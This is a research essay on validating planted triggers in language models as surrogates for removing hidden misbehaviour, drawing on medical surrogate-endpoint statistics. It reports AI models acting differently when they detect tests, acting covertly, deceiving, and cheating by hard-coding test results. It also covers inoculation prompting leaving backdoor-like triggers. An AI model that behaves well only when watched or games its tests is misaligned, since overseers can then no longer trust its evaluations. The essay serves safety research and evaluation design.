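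The models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that when Schoen and colleagues, who ran the study, added or removed such remarks, the rate of covert actions changed. Covert actions were rarer when the model was reasoning about a test. Awareness of testing could therefore explain part of the fall, but the experiment does not show how much.

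In principle, better test recognition could account for most of the measured drop. Suppose a model acts covertly in 1 per cent of the situations it classifies as tests and in 20 per cent of the rest. If it recognises 40 per cent of tests, its measured rate is 12.4 per cent. If training changes only that share, raising it to 95 per cent, the measured rate falls to about 2 per cent. With real users, whom the model rarely mistakes for testers, the rate stays near 20 per cent.

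Evidence from other models is mixed. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* discusses an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour on a set of tests, but misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time when researchers reduced the internal activity associated with being tested. Altering a model's activations can have other effects, so awareness of being tested may not explain the whole difference. By contrast, Knecht and colleagues found in 2026 that adding or removing remarks about testing had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

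What a model writes is only a surrogate for what it has detected, so testers cannot reliably get round the problem by discarding every transcript in which the model mentions a test. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.5 spontaneously mentioned being tested in 11.0 per cent of cases and Opus 4.6 in only 2.3 per cent. Yet when the institute asked the models afterwards whether they had been in a test, detection rose from 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5 to 45.5 per cent for Opus 4.6.

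In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that a simple probe of the activations could tell test prompts from real conversations better than chance in each of six open models. Yet an AI judge found no sign of awareness of being tested in at least 93.9 per cent of the answers. The probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test, so neither measure could substitute for the other.

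More realistic tests would help, but only to a limited extent. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that some of the worst risks arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't yet do. A model given such work therefore has good reason to suspect a test, however convincing the details. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to judge one leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

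### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting lets a trainer use flawed data without the model picking up the flaw as a habit. The trainer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait during training, then leaves it out when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of code that cheats by hard-coding the expected test results. If the training prompt asks for hard-coded results, the model is following an instruction when it cheats, and it is less likely to cheat when nobody has asked it to.

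Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, by Tan and colleagues, shows how selective this can be. All the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained with the added instruction "You always speak in Spanish" learned to write in capitals but still answered in English.

The method also reduced the misbehaviour that followed from cheating in MacDiarmid's study, by 75 to 90 per cent, and Anthropic has started using it to train Claude. But *how hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* reports that simple instructions failed on more realistic examples of cheating. The only instruction that worked was based heavily on the prompt that had generated the examples.

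Even where inoculation succeeds, the trait may still appear when a prompt resembles the training instruction. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, call this leakage and define it as the rate of the trait under prompts that do not ask for it. That restriction matters because the training instruction is often something like "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and a model that misbehaves when given it may only be obeying. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained small Qwen models on bad advice with that instruction. The models gave misaligned answers 1.2 per cent of the time without it and 48.1 per cent with it, though some of the 48.1 per cent may be obedience. More worryingly, vaguer prompts about risky advice or unusual tips also raised the rate.

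*Conditional misalignment* gives several further results.

| Model and training data | Exact training instruction | Similar or opposite instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, answers that fit Hitler's biography | claims to be Hitler almost every time | from 0 to 90% for one harmless instruction, depending on the training run |
| GPT-4.1, false trivia answers written by another model | 21.6% misaligned | some misalignment |
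| GPT-4.1, false trivia answers it wrote itself | 11.6% misaligned | none found |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, false trivia answers without reasoning | 18.4% misaligned | not compared here |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, false trivia answers with reasoning | 3.1% misaligned | about the same as before training |

For the Hitler data, the training instruction was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no instruction, seven of the ten inoculated models claimed to be Hitler at most 1 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for models without inoculation. The harmless instruction in the table was "When roleplaying, be funny!". Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back in some models. With a differently worded inoculation prompt, the persona returned only under instructions very close to that prompt, so these rates are a poor guide to what another prompt would do.

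*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) built its training instructions around an invented marker word. Every new prompt that resembled those instructions raised misalignment, and prompts that negated the instructions often did too. The size of the effect varied widely between training runs.

In tests by Kwon and colleagues, similarity between activations predicted which prompts were dangerous better than similarity between texts did. They compared the model's activations just before it answered with its average activations on the inoculated training examples. In the smaller Qwen model, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misaligned answers across prompts, against 0.67 for text similarity. For a model inoculated against writing in capitals, the figures were 0.90 and −0.24. A developer who wrote the instruction can calculate the activation similarity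 without first removing the behaviour, but still has to think of the prompts to try. The activation-shift distance of Bouger and colleagues could be calculated only after the behaviour had been removed.

#### A backdoor made by the cure

Inoculation can unintentionally leave a model with something much like a sleeper agent's backdoor. Dymkiewicz and colleagues trace leakage to training data in which every example carries the same instruction, because the model cannot learn from such data where the trait should stop.

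They therefore added clean examples under neutral prompts, unrelated prompts and prompts that contradicted the instruction. Of the 5,000 training examples, 3,750 had the unwanted trait and 1,250 were repeats of 250 clean ones. Across five settings, average leakage fell to about the level of models trained only on clean data. Putting the instruction on a clean example by mistake did little harm, but leaving it off a bad one let the trait reappear in ordinary use.

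The exact instruction still set off the trait, as intended. To restrict access further, the team tied the trait to a nonsense password, "dziew", which a developer could strip from users' messages. This mostly worked, though in some settings the password alone brought back part of the trait.

Inoculation resembles training on the test in one respect, because it lowers the rate of misbehaviour specifically when the instruction is absent, as it is in the standard test. But the developer knows the instruction, so they can test with it to look for any misbehaviour that remains. When a model picks up misbehaviour by accident from a large training set, the developer often doesn't know where to look.

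### Training that did carry over

The advice data shows that training can improve behaviour well beyond the training examples. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found broader evidence of this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, although they set out to raise test scores. They had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards). For each kind, an agent repeatedly proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour, and checked the result on several public tests.

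The best methods also reduced misbehaviour on a test the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. In these results, a fall in the test scores was a fair sign that misbehaviour had fallen elsewhere. The best methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

Three things may explain why the scores held up here but not with the honeypots. The agents had to improve several tests together, which makes it harder to succeed by learning the quirks of one. They also had to preserve the model's general abilities, so refusing everything would not have worked. Finally, the ten failures are well characterised, as the title says. Public tests of flattery may cover most of its forms, while three honeypots cover only a little of what an autonomous agent might do wrong.

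Training on explanations has limits too. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used generated documents to teach models that cheating on tasks is compatible with being a good assistant, in the hope that cheating would then not lead to worse behaviour. The models came to approve of cheating, but when reinforcement learning taught them to cheat, they became significantly more misaligned, and more so than models whose prompts permitted cheating. Someone who had only asked the models about their beliefs would have had reason to think the documents had worked. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where training rewards it.

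Jack Lindsey gave a gloomier overall judgement in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement, not a count, and the team investigates incidents of unwanted behaviour, so it probably sees more failures than successes. Still, the judgement came seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, from the same company and from people with access to its models' training. Developers have good reason to avoid using at least one test, or anything built like it, either for training or for choosing a method, as Chen and colleagues did.

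## Validating a planted trigger across many training procedures

A company that changes a product built on a language model can score the change within hours on a fixed set of test tasks. To find out whether users will be better off, it runs an A/B test, which gives the new version to randomly chosen users while the rest keep the old one. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) of Spotify works out when a company can rely on the score and skip the A/B test. The method, borrowed from medicine, is to check across many past changes whether their effects on the score predicted their effects on users.

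A developer with a planted trigger can do the same. Each training procedure counts as one trial, with one effect on the response rate to the trigger (S) and one on the target behaviour (T).

### Surrogates that work inside each trial and fail across trials

Under Prentice's capture condition, the treatment tells us nothing more about T once we know S. Schultzberg proves that this condition and trial-level surrogacy are independent, so a surrogate can have either one without the other. The proof consists of two invented cases. In the first, four kinds of change are equally common:

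| Effect on S | Change in T per unit of S | Effect on T |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1 |

Every change affects T only through S, so the capture condition holds in all four rows. But half of the changes that raise S by 1 raise T and half lower it, and the same is true of changes that raise S by 2. Knowing how a change affects S therefore doesn't help predict whether it raises or lowers T.

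In the second case, each change raises S by exactly as much as it raises T, on average, and each person's S and T also vary for unrelated reasons. A change's average effect on S then predicts its average effect on T perfectly. But the capture condition fails, because S is only a noisy sign of what the change did to a particular person, so knowing which version that person had still improves a prediction of T.

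The first case is the dangerous one for planted triggers. Models that lose the trigger under honesty training might also become less deceptive, while models that lose it under some other training become more deceptive. A team that trained all its models the same way would not discover this difference, even if it studied a thousand of them.

### Noise makes a good surrogate look bad

A team never sees the true effects of a procedure, only estimates from a limited number of prompts and training runs. Noise in these estimates weakens the measured relationship between S and T:

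measured R² = κ_S × κ_T × true R²

Each κ is a reliability, the variance of the true effects divided by the sum of that variance and the noise variance. In Schultzberg's main example, an AI customer-support agent, the true effects on the score have a variance of 4 and noise adds 1, so κ_S is 0.8. The true effects on users have a variance of 0.09 and noise adds another 0.09, so κ_T is 0.5. If the true R² is 0.6, the team will measure about 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24 and may discard a useful score.

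Rare behaviour makes this worse. Suppose T is around 2 per cent, the true effects of different procedures have a standard deviation of half a percentage point, and the team checks 1,000 replies from each model. Then κ_T is about 0.39, and a true R² of 0.6 will show up as an observed R² of 0.23 even if the team measures S perfectly.

The remedy is to estimate the noise variance and subtract it. In simulations with 200 past changes, a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as signal, the estimated R² averaged 0.13 without the correction and 0.53 with it. The correction assumes that errors in S and errors in T are unrelated. When Schultzberg set the correlation between these errors to 0.5, the estimate was 0.98 for a true R² of 0.6.

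Developers could easily make that mistake. If they measure S and T in the same trained copy of a model, any accident of that training run affects both. It is safer to train separate copies with different random seeds and measure S in some and T in the others.

### Ship, test or kill

Schultzberg turns the relationship into a rule with three outcomes. The company ships a change if, given the change's score, the chance that it fails to help users is at most some limit, such as 10 per cent. It drops the change if the chance that it helps is at most 10 per cent. It runs an A/B test on any other change.

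For the support agent, with a true R² of 0.6, the company ships changes that raise the score by at least 2.94 percentage points and rejects those that lower it by at least 3.02. It ships 14 per cent of changes and rejects 6 per cent on this basis, but the other 80 per cent still need an A/B test, so even a fairly good surrogate replaces only a minority of the direct measurements. With an R² of 0.9 and everything else the same, the threshold for shipping falls to 1.85 points.

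These thresholds assume that the company knows the relationship exactly. In simulations, it had to estimate the relationship from past changes and aimed for an error rate of 5 per cent. It exceeded that rate in a fifth of the runs with 100 past changes and in 6 per cent of the runs with 400.

Schultzberg also tried the method on real data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on its readers. An AI judge rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how often they clicked. Both measurements were fairly precise, with reliabilities of 0.93 and 0.74, but the corrected R² across 183 headline changes was only 0.023. The rule would have required a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale to ship a change without a test, so all 183 changes went to A/B tests. The rule worked as intended on a bad surrogate, but this was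 an easy case because there was little reason to expect clear headlines to get more clicks.

### Judges that treat the two versions differently

The AI judge is a separate source of error. If it is equally accurate on the old and new versions, it only shrinks the measured effects. In the support-agent example, the judge recognises 90 per cent of good answers and 95 per cent of bad ones, so a true improvement of 2.0 points is measured as 1.7. But if the judge is 3 points worse at recognising good answers from the new version, perhaps because of their style, the same improvement is measured as a loss of 0.25 points. Adding more test tasks reduces random error but does not correct this bias.

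Training that removes a planted trigger often changes a model's style, and researchers often use an AI judge to count the target behaviour. Suppose a model deceives users in 10 per cent of conversations both before and after training. If the judge catches 90 per cent of these conversations before training but only 60 per cent afterwards, because the model now sounds more polite, measured deception falls from 9 to 6 per cent even though the model deceives users as often as before. Researchers therefore need human labels for some replies from both the treated and the untreated model to check the judge's accuracy on each.

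### A worked prediction

Suppose a developer has tried many training procedures and measured S and T under each. On average the procedures lowered the response rate by 40 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 25, and the target behaviour by 10 points, with a standard deviation of 15. A new procedure lowers the response rate by 80 points. If the effects follow a normal distribution,

expected fall in T = 10 + √R² × (15 / 25) × (80 − 40)

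and the standard deviation of the error in this prediction is 15 × √(1 − R²).

| | R² = 0.6 | R² = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected fall in T | 29 points | 21 points |
| Standard deviation of the error | 9.5 points | 13.4 points |
| Chance that T falls by less than 20 points | 18% | 48% |
| Chance that T does not fall at all | 0.1% | 6% |
| Fall in S needed for a 90% chance that T falls by at least 20 points | 88 points | 141 points |

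Without the trigger, the developer would have expected T to fall by 10 points, with a 75 per cent chance that the fall was less than 20. An R² of 0.6 improves greatly on that. With an R² of 0.2, the trigger still helps to show whether T fell at all, but it cannot give 90 per cent confidence in a fall of 20 points, because the trigger's response rate would have to fall by 141 points and the most it can fall is 100.

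The normal model is rough because rates can't go below 0 or above 100 per cent. If the target behaviour started at 40 per cent, the model with R² = 0.6 gives an 11 per cent chance that it fell by more than 40 points, which is impossible. The relationship will probably also flatten as either rate approaches zero, which is where developers most want to use it.

Training can also reduce unwanted behaviour as predicted without removing it. If the rate of misbehaviour falls 29 points from 40 per cent, the model still misbehaves in 11 per cent of cases. The response rate to the planted trigger may have fallen from 82 to 2 per cent, making the behaviour look as if it had been removed.

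### Procedures that don't belong together

A large collection of past procedures can mislead if it mixes different kinds. Schultzberg constructs two classes of change in which S and T are unrelated within each class, but one class has higher average effects on both. Pooling them gives an R² of 0.81. With fine-tuning, the two classes might be light training, which changes every behaviour a little, and heavy training, which changes every behaviour a lot. The pooled R² would then reflect the difference between heavy and light training, and the trigger would not help a developer choose between two heavy procedures.

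The two organisms of He and colleagues, one cheating on planted hints and the other giving harmful advice, provide a small real example. These are the rates after removal in GPT-OSS-20B for five versions of the training:

| Removal training | Cheating on hints (S) | Harmful advice (T) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 3.83% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 0.25% |
| Reinforcement learning after brief fine-tuning | 7.2% | 3.15% |
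| PEARL | 2.0% | 0.13% |
| PEARL after brief fine-tuning | 3.6% | 1.02% |

Across the five procedures, R² is about 0.32. With so few data points, the estimate is very imprecise, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.97. The hint also did not reveal a large difference between two of the procedures. Skipping the brief fine-tuning before reinforcement learning cut harmful advice from 3.15 to 0.25 per cent but hardly changed the rate of cheating.

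If a model with no removal training is added as a sixth data point, with cheating at 70.3 per cent and harmful advice at 29.5 per cent, R² rises to 0.99. On this evidence, the hint is a doubtful way to choose between removal methods. It is a very good way to tell whether a model has had any removal training, but the developer already knows that.

One protection is to define the class of procedures before looking at the results, and another is to estimate the relationship separately for each class. *Bayesian hierarchical meta‐analytic methods for modeling surrogate relationships* does the latter for cancer drugs, fitting a separate line and amount of scatter for each class of treatment. Neither protects against a class that nobody has noticed. When Schultzberg let a fifth of the changes come from a hidden group with a weaker link between S and T, the estimate of R² was about right, but 26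 per cent of the shipped changes failed to help users, against a promised limit of 10 per cent.

### What to measure when T is out of reach

The analysis so far assumes that the developer has measured T for every past procedure, which is usually impossible when the target is unplanted deception or sabotage. A developer who can't measure the target needs another behaviour they can measure, and a reason to think it responds to training as the target does.

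#### Behaviours planted by a separate team

One team could plant a set of misbehaviours and keep them secret from a second team, which plants the trigger and chooses the training. The number of measurements is then limited only by the resources available, and the secrecy prevents the second team from tailoring the training to the planted misbehaviours.

The weakness is that both S and the substitute for T are then planted. If the two teams use similar methods, their behaviours may disappear together because both are shallow, which would make R² too high. *Conditional misalignment* cites work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that narrow and broad misalignment have distinct representations inside a model. A narrow trigger may therefore be a good surrogate for another narrow planted habit but a poor one for a broad tendency. The harmful advice in the experiment by He and colleagues is a better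 example for the second team to copy, because it emerged as a side effect of other training.

Planting can also damage a model in ways that the rate of the planted behaviour does not reveal. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, describe two organisms that both showed the planted behaviour about 71 per cent of the time, though one answered ordinary questions normally and the other kept repeating itself. They recommend checking general knowledge, the quality of ordinary conversation, and whether the model's reasoning and internal activations still resemble those of the original. They also suggest averaging the organism's weights with the original's, which undoes some of the damage but weakens the planted behaviour somewhat. A damaged model is poorly suited to studying removal, but nobody has shown that these checks predict how hard a planted behaviour is to remove.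 The paper's evidence is about how well interpretability tools find the behaviour.

Some planted behaviours never take hold. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that the researchers dropped one of five planned organisms because fewer than a fifth of its 25 training runs produced a measurable effect. They kept the other four but excluded runs in which planting had failed. Excluding those runs is legitimate because the decision depends only on measurements made before the training under test. Dropping a model because the later training went badly would repeat the mistake that the CAST-II trial exposed when heart patients died in the first two weeks of treatment.

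#### Known natural faults

Existing models flatter users, cheat on programming tasks and refuse to discuss censored subjects. Nobody planted these faults as a test, and they occur often enough to measure. They result from the same long training as the target behaviour, so they are the most natural members of its class.

These faults are still a selected group, though, because developers know about them through their frequency or conspicuousness. The behaviour developers fear most may be rare or well hidden. An unconcealed fault may respond to training quite differently from one that depends on the model detecting when people are watching. Developers also train against well-known faults, so a low rate afterwards may reflect training on that fault alone, as with Anthropic's blackmail scenarios.

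#### Later incidents

Misbehaviour that appears after release is the real T, so there is no doubt about its class. But it is hard to use for comparing training procedures, because released models differ in much more than one procedure, users report only what they notice, and the reports arrive too late to help with that release.

The developer also releases only models that passed its tests, perhaps including the trigger test. Schultzberg shows that this selection can make the surrogate look stronger, although one might expect the narrower range of S among released models to make it look weaker. After the selection, the remaining spread in the estimates can be smaller than the noise that the correction subtracts. The correction then gives an impossible result, which the usual repair turns into a perfect relationship. In one example, a true R² of 0.6 comes out as 1. The analyst can avoid this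 by modelling the selection, but only if someone recorded the rule for deciding which models to release.

Planted behaviours are the only substitute likely to supply enough cases to estimate how removal of the trigger relates to removal of unwanted behaviour, but natural faults are a better check on that relationship. A developer could fit the relationship on planted behaviours and then test whether it predicts what happened to natural faults. If it doesn't, the trigger tracks only planted behaviour. Incidents can show that a trusted trigger has failed, but they will rarely be numerous or comparable enough to validate one.

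### Taking a trigger to a new setting

*Five criteria for using a surrogate endpoint to predict treatment effect* (Baker, 2017) sets out what medical researchers should check before relying on a surrogate in a new trial. Two of the criteria are statistical, and both use a line fitted through past trials and forced through zero, so that a treatment with no effect on S has no predicted effect on T.

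- **An acceptable sample size multiplier.** Predicting T from S is less certain than measuring T, so a trial that relies on S needs more patients for the same precision. The multiplier is how many times more. Researchers have to decide whether the time saved is worth it.
- **An acceptable prediction separation score.** This is the difference between the largest and smallest predictions for the past trials, divided by the width of the prediction interval in the middle. Above 1, the intervals at the two ends don't overlap, so S can at least tell the best treatments from the worst.

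If the falls in S in the invented example ranged from 0 to 90 points, the separation score would be about 0.7 with an R² of 0.6 and 0.4 with an R² of 0.2, both short of 1. The line through zero would predict that the new procedure reduces T by 25 points rather than 29. But forcing the line through zero is questionable for planted triggers, because a procedure may reduce the target behaviour without affecting a trigger that is hard to remove.

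Baker's other three criteria depend on judgement:

- **The new treatment works by a similar mechanism to the earlier ones.** For models, a relationship measured under supervised fine-tuning would not cover reinforcement learning or direct editing of the weights.
- **Patients get similar secondary treatments after doctors measure the surrogate.** A developer that used to release models straight after the trigger test, and now tunes them for a product first, has broken this condition.
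- **There is a negligible risk of harmful side effects after that measurement.** A later round of reinforcement learning that rewards cheating would be such a risk, however well the trigger predicted T on the day of the test.

A new setting may satisfy all five and still differ somewhat from the old ones. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, ask how far the link between S and T would have to shift before a treatment that improves S makes T worse. They start from one completed study, generate many slightly different versions of the link, and use each to calculate the effect on T in a new study that measured only S. The share of versions in which the treatment does harm is called the resilience probability. (The name is confusing, since a high value means that the conclusion is fragile.)

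Suppose an earlier study implies that, given the response rates in the new models, the target behaviour should fall from 40 to 15 per cent. If the errors in those two figures in the new setting have standard deviations of 10 and 15 points, the predicted fall of 25 points has a standard deviation of 18, and the chance that the behaviour actually rose is about 8 per cent. If both standard deviations are doubled, the chance is about 24 per cent.

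With only one earlier study, an analyst has to guess how much the link could shift. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (Hsiao and Parast, 2026) instead uses several completed studies to estimate how much the link varies between them. This suits a developer with results from many past training procedures. The estimate covers only the kind of variation already seen, so it can't be used to predict whether a new kind of training would break the link altogether.

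*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a worst-case measure, which is the least that a surrogate could explain about individual treatment effects, given what the data can't rule out. The measure shrinks towards zero when the surrogate might mislead. Much of the uncertainty arises because the same patient is never observed both treated and untreated. A developer who can copy a model can observe both, and so needs less of this protection. The paper's method for applying results to a new population is more relevant. It adjusts for a different mix of patients, or of model sizes and families when applied to models, but assumes that patients with the same measured characteristics respond in the same way in both populations.

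### A protocol for a planted trigger

*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* gives medical researchers a checklist for planning trials that use a surrogate. Nothing comparable seems to exist for planted triggers.

1. **Fix the claim in advance.** Write down the target behaviour or its substitute, the class of training procedures, the fall in T that would matter, and the acceptable chance of being wrong.
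2. **Plant several unlike triggers.** Vary the response and the method of planting as well as the string. Put them in separate copies of the model, since records planted together can affect each other. Check that each one works, and drop failures before the training under test begins.
3. **Run a control.** For every procedure, give another copy equally long untargeted training at the same learning rate. Record how much further S and T fall under the procedure than under the control.
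4. **Measure S and T in separately trained copies.** Repeat each run with several random seeds to estimate the noise, and have people check the judge on replies from treated and untreated models.
5. **Take a second reading.** Give every copy the same further training, count S and T again, and base the prediction on the later figures.
6. **Predict procedures that the estimate has not used.** Leave out one procedure at a time, fit the relationship to the rest, and compare the prediction for the missing one with its measured T.
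7. **Keep auditing.** Once the trigger is in use, continue to measure T for a random share of the procedures that pass.

The control in step 3 also partly solves the pooling problem. Heavy training lowers both S and T more than light training does, and subtracting the effect of an equally heavy control removes much of that shared difference.

*Evaluating surrogates for overall survival in the adjuvant treatment of bladder cancer* provides a model for step 6. The researchers left out each trial in turn, and the true effect on survival always fell within the 95 per cent prediction interval. They then predicted that treatment in a Spanish trial from outside their data would multiply the death rate by 0.53. The actual figure was 0.38, which counts as a success because the interval ran from 0.34 to 0.83, but an interval that wide would include the effect of almost any useful drug. A team should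 therefore report how wide its intervals are as well as how often they contain the true effect.

Using several triggers helps only if the team decides beforehand how to combine their results. If the team waits and picks the trigger with the highest R², that trigger may have the highest R² only by chance. Under a cautious rule, the team would accept a new procedure only if every validated trigger predicts a large enough fall in T, and would measure T directly when the triggers disagree.

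Most of the expense comes from the number of procedures. If a team measures an R² of 0.6 across 20 procedures, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.26 to 0.82, even with no noise in the individual effects. With 100 procedures it is 0.47 to 0.71. A hundred short fine-tuning runs on a small model are affordable, and AI agents at Anthropic have already searched for training methods using runs of about half an hour each. To check whether the result carries over to a much larger model, the team then needs the resilience measures and at least a few direct measurements of T in that model.

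### Random audits

A developer who trusts a trigger stops measuring T when the trigger's result is favourable, and so loses the data that would show the trigger had stopped working. Schultzberg proves that the remaining data can't make up for this, because the results from the tested changes are consistent with any failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent among the changes that ship without a test.

In one simulation, large gains in the score stop helping users partway through, as might happen if engineers had learned to raise the judge's score without helping users. The company still ships about 19 of every 150 changes without a test, and 31 per cent of those fail to help users, against a promised limit of 10 per cent. A statistical alarm on the changes that still go to A/B tests detects the problem in only 1.7 per cent of runs. When the company also tests a random 40 per cent of the changes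 it would have shipped without a test, the alarm detects the problem in 96 per cent of runs, typically after three or four rounds.

Planted triggers are likely to deteriorate in the same way. Engineers who know that a model must pass the trigger test will keep the training methods whose models pass it, including some that affect only the trigger. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem* argues more generally that a correlation between a surrogate and its target does not show that the two will keep improving together as people optimise the surrogate harder. Even without deliberate tuning, a team that stops training as soon as S clears the threshold will end up with models near it, where the risk of error is highest.

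The audits have to be random because a team that picks which models to check will tend to pick the convenient ones. They also have to measure T with prompts and judges that the engineers have not used in training. If T is too rare to count, the audit can use a fresh set of behaviours from the separate planting team, though it then tests only whether the trigger still tracks planted behaviour. If an audit finds that T fell much less than predicted, the developer should return to measuring T for every procedure until it has enough new results to re-estimate the relationship.
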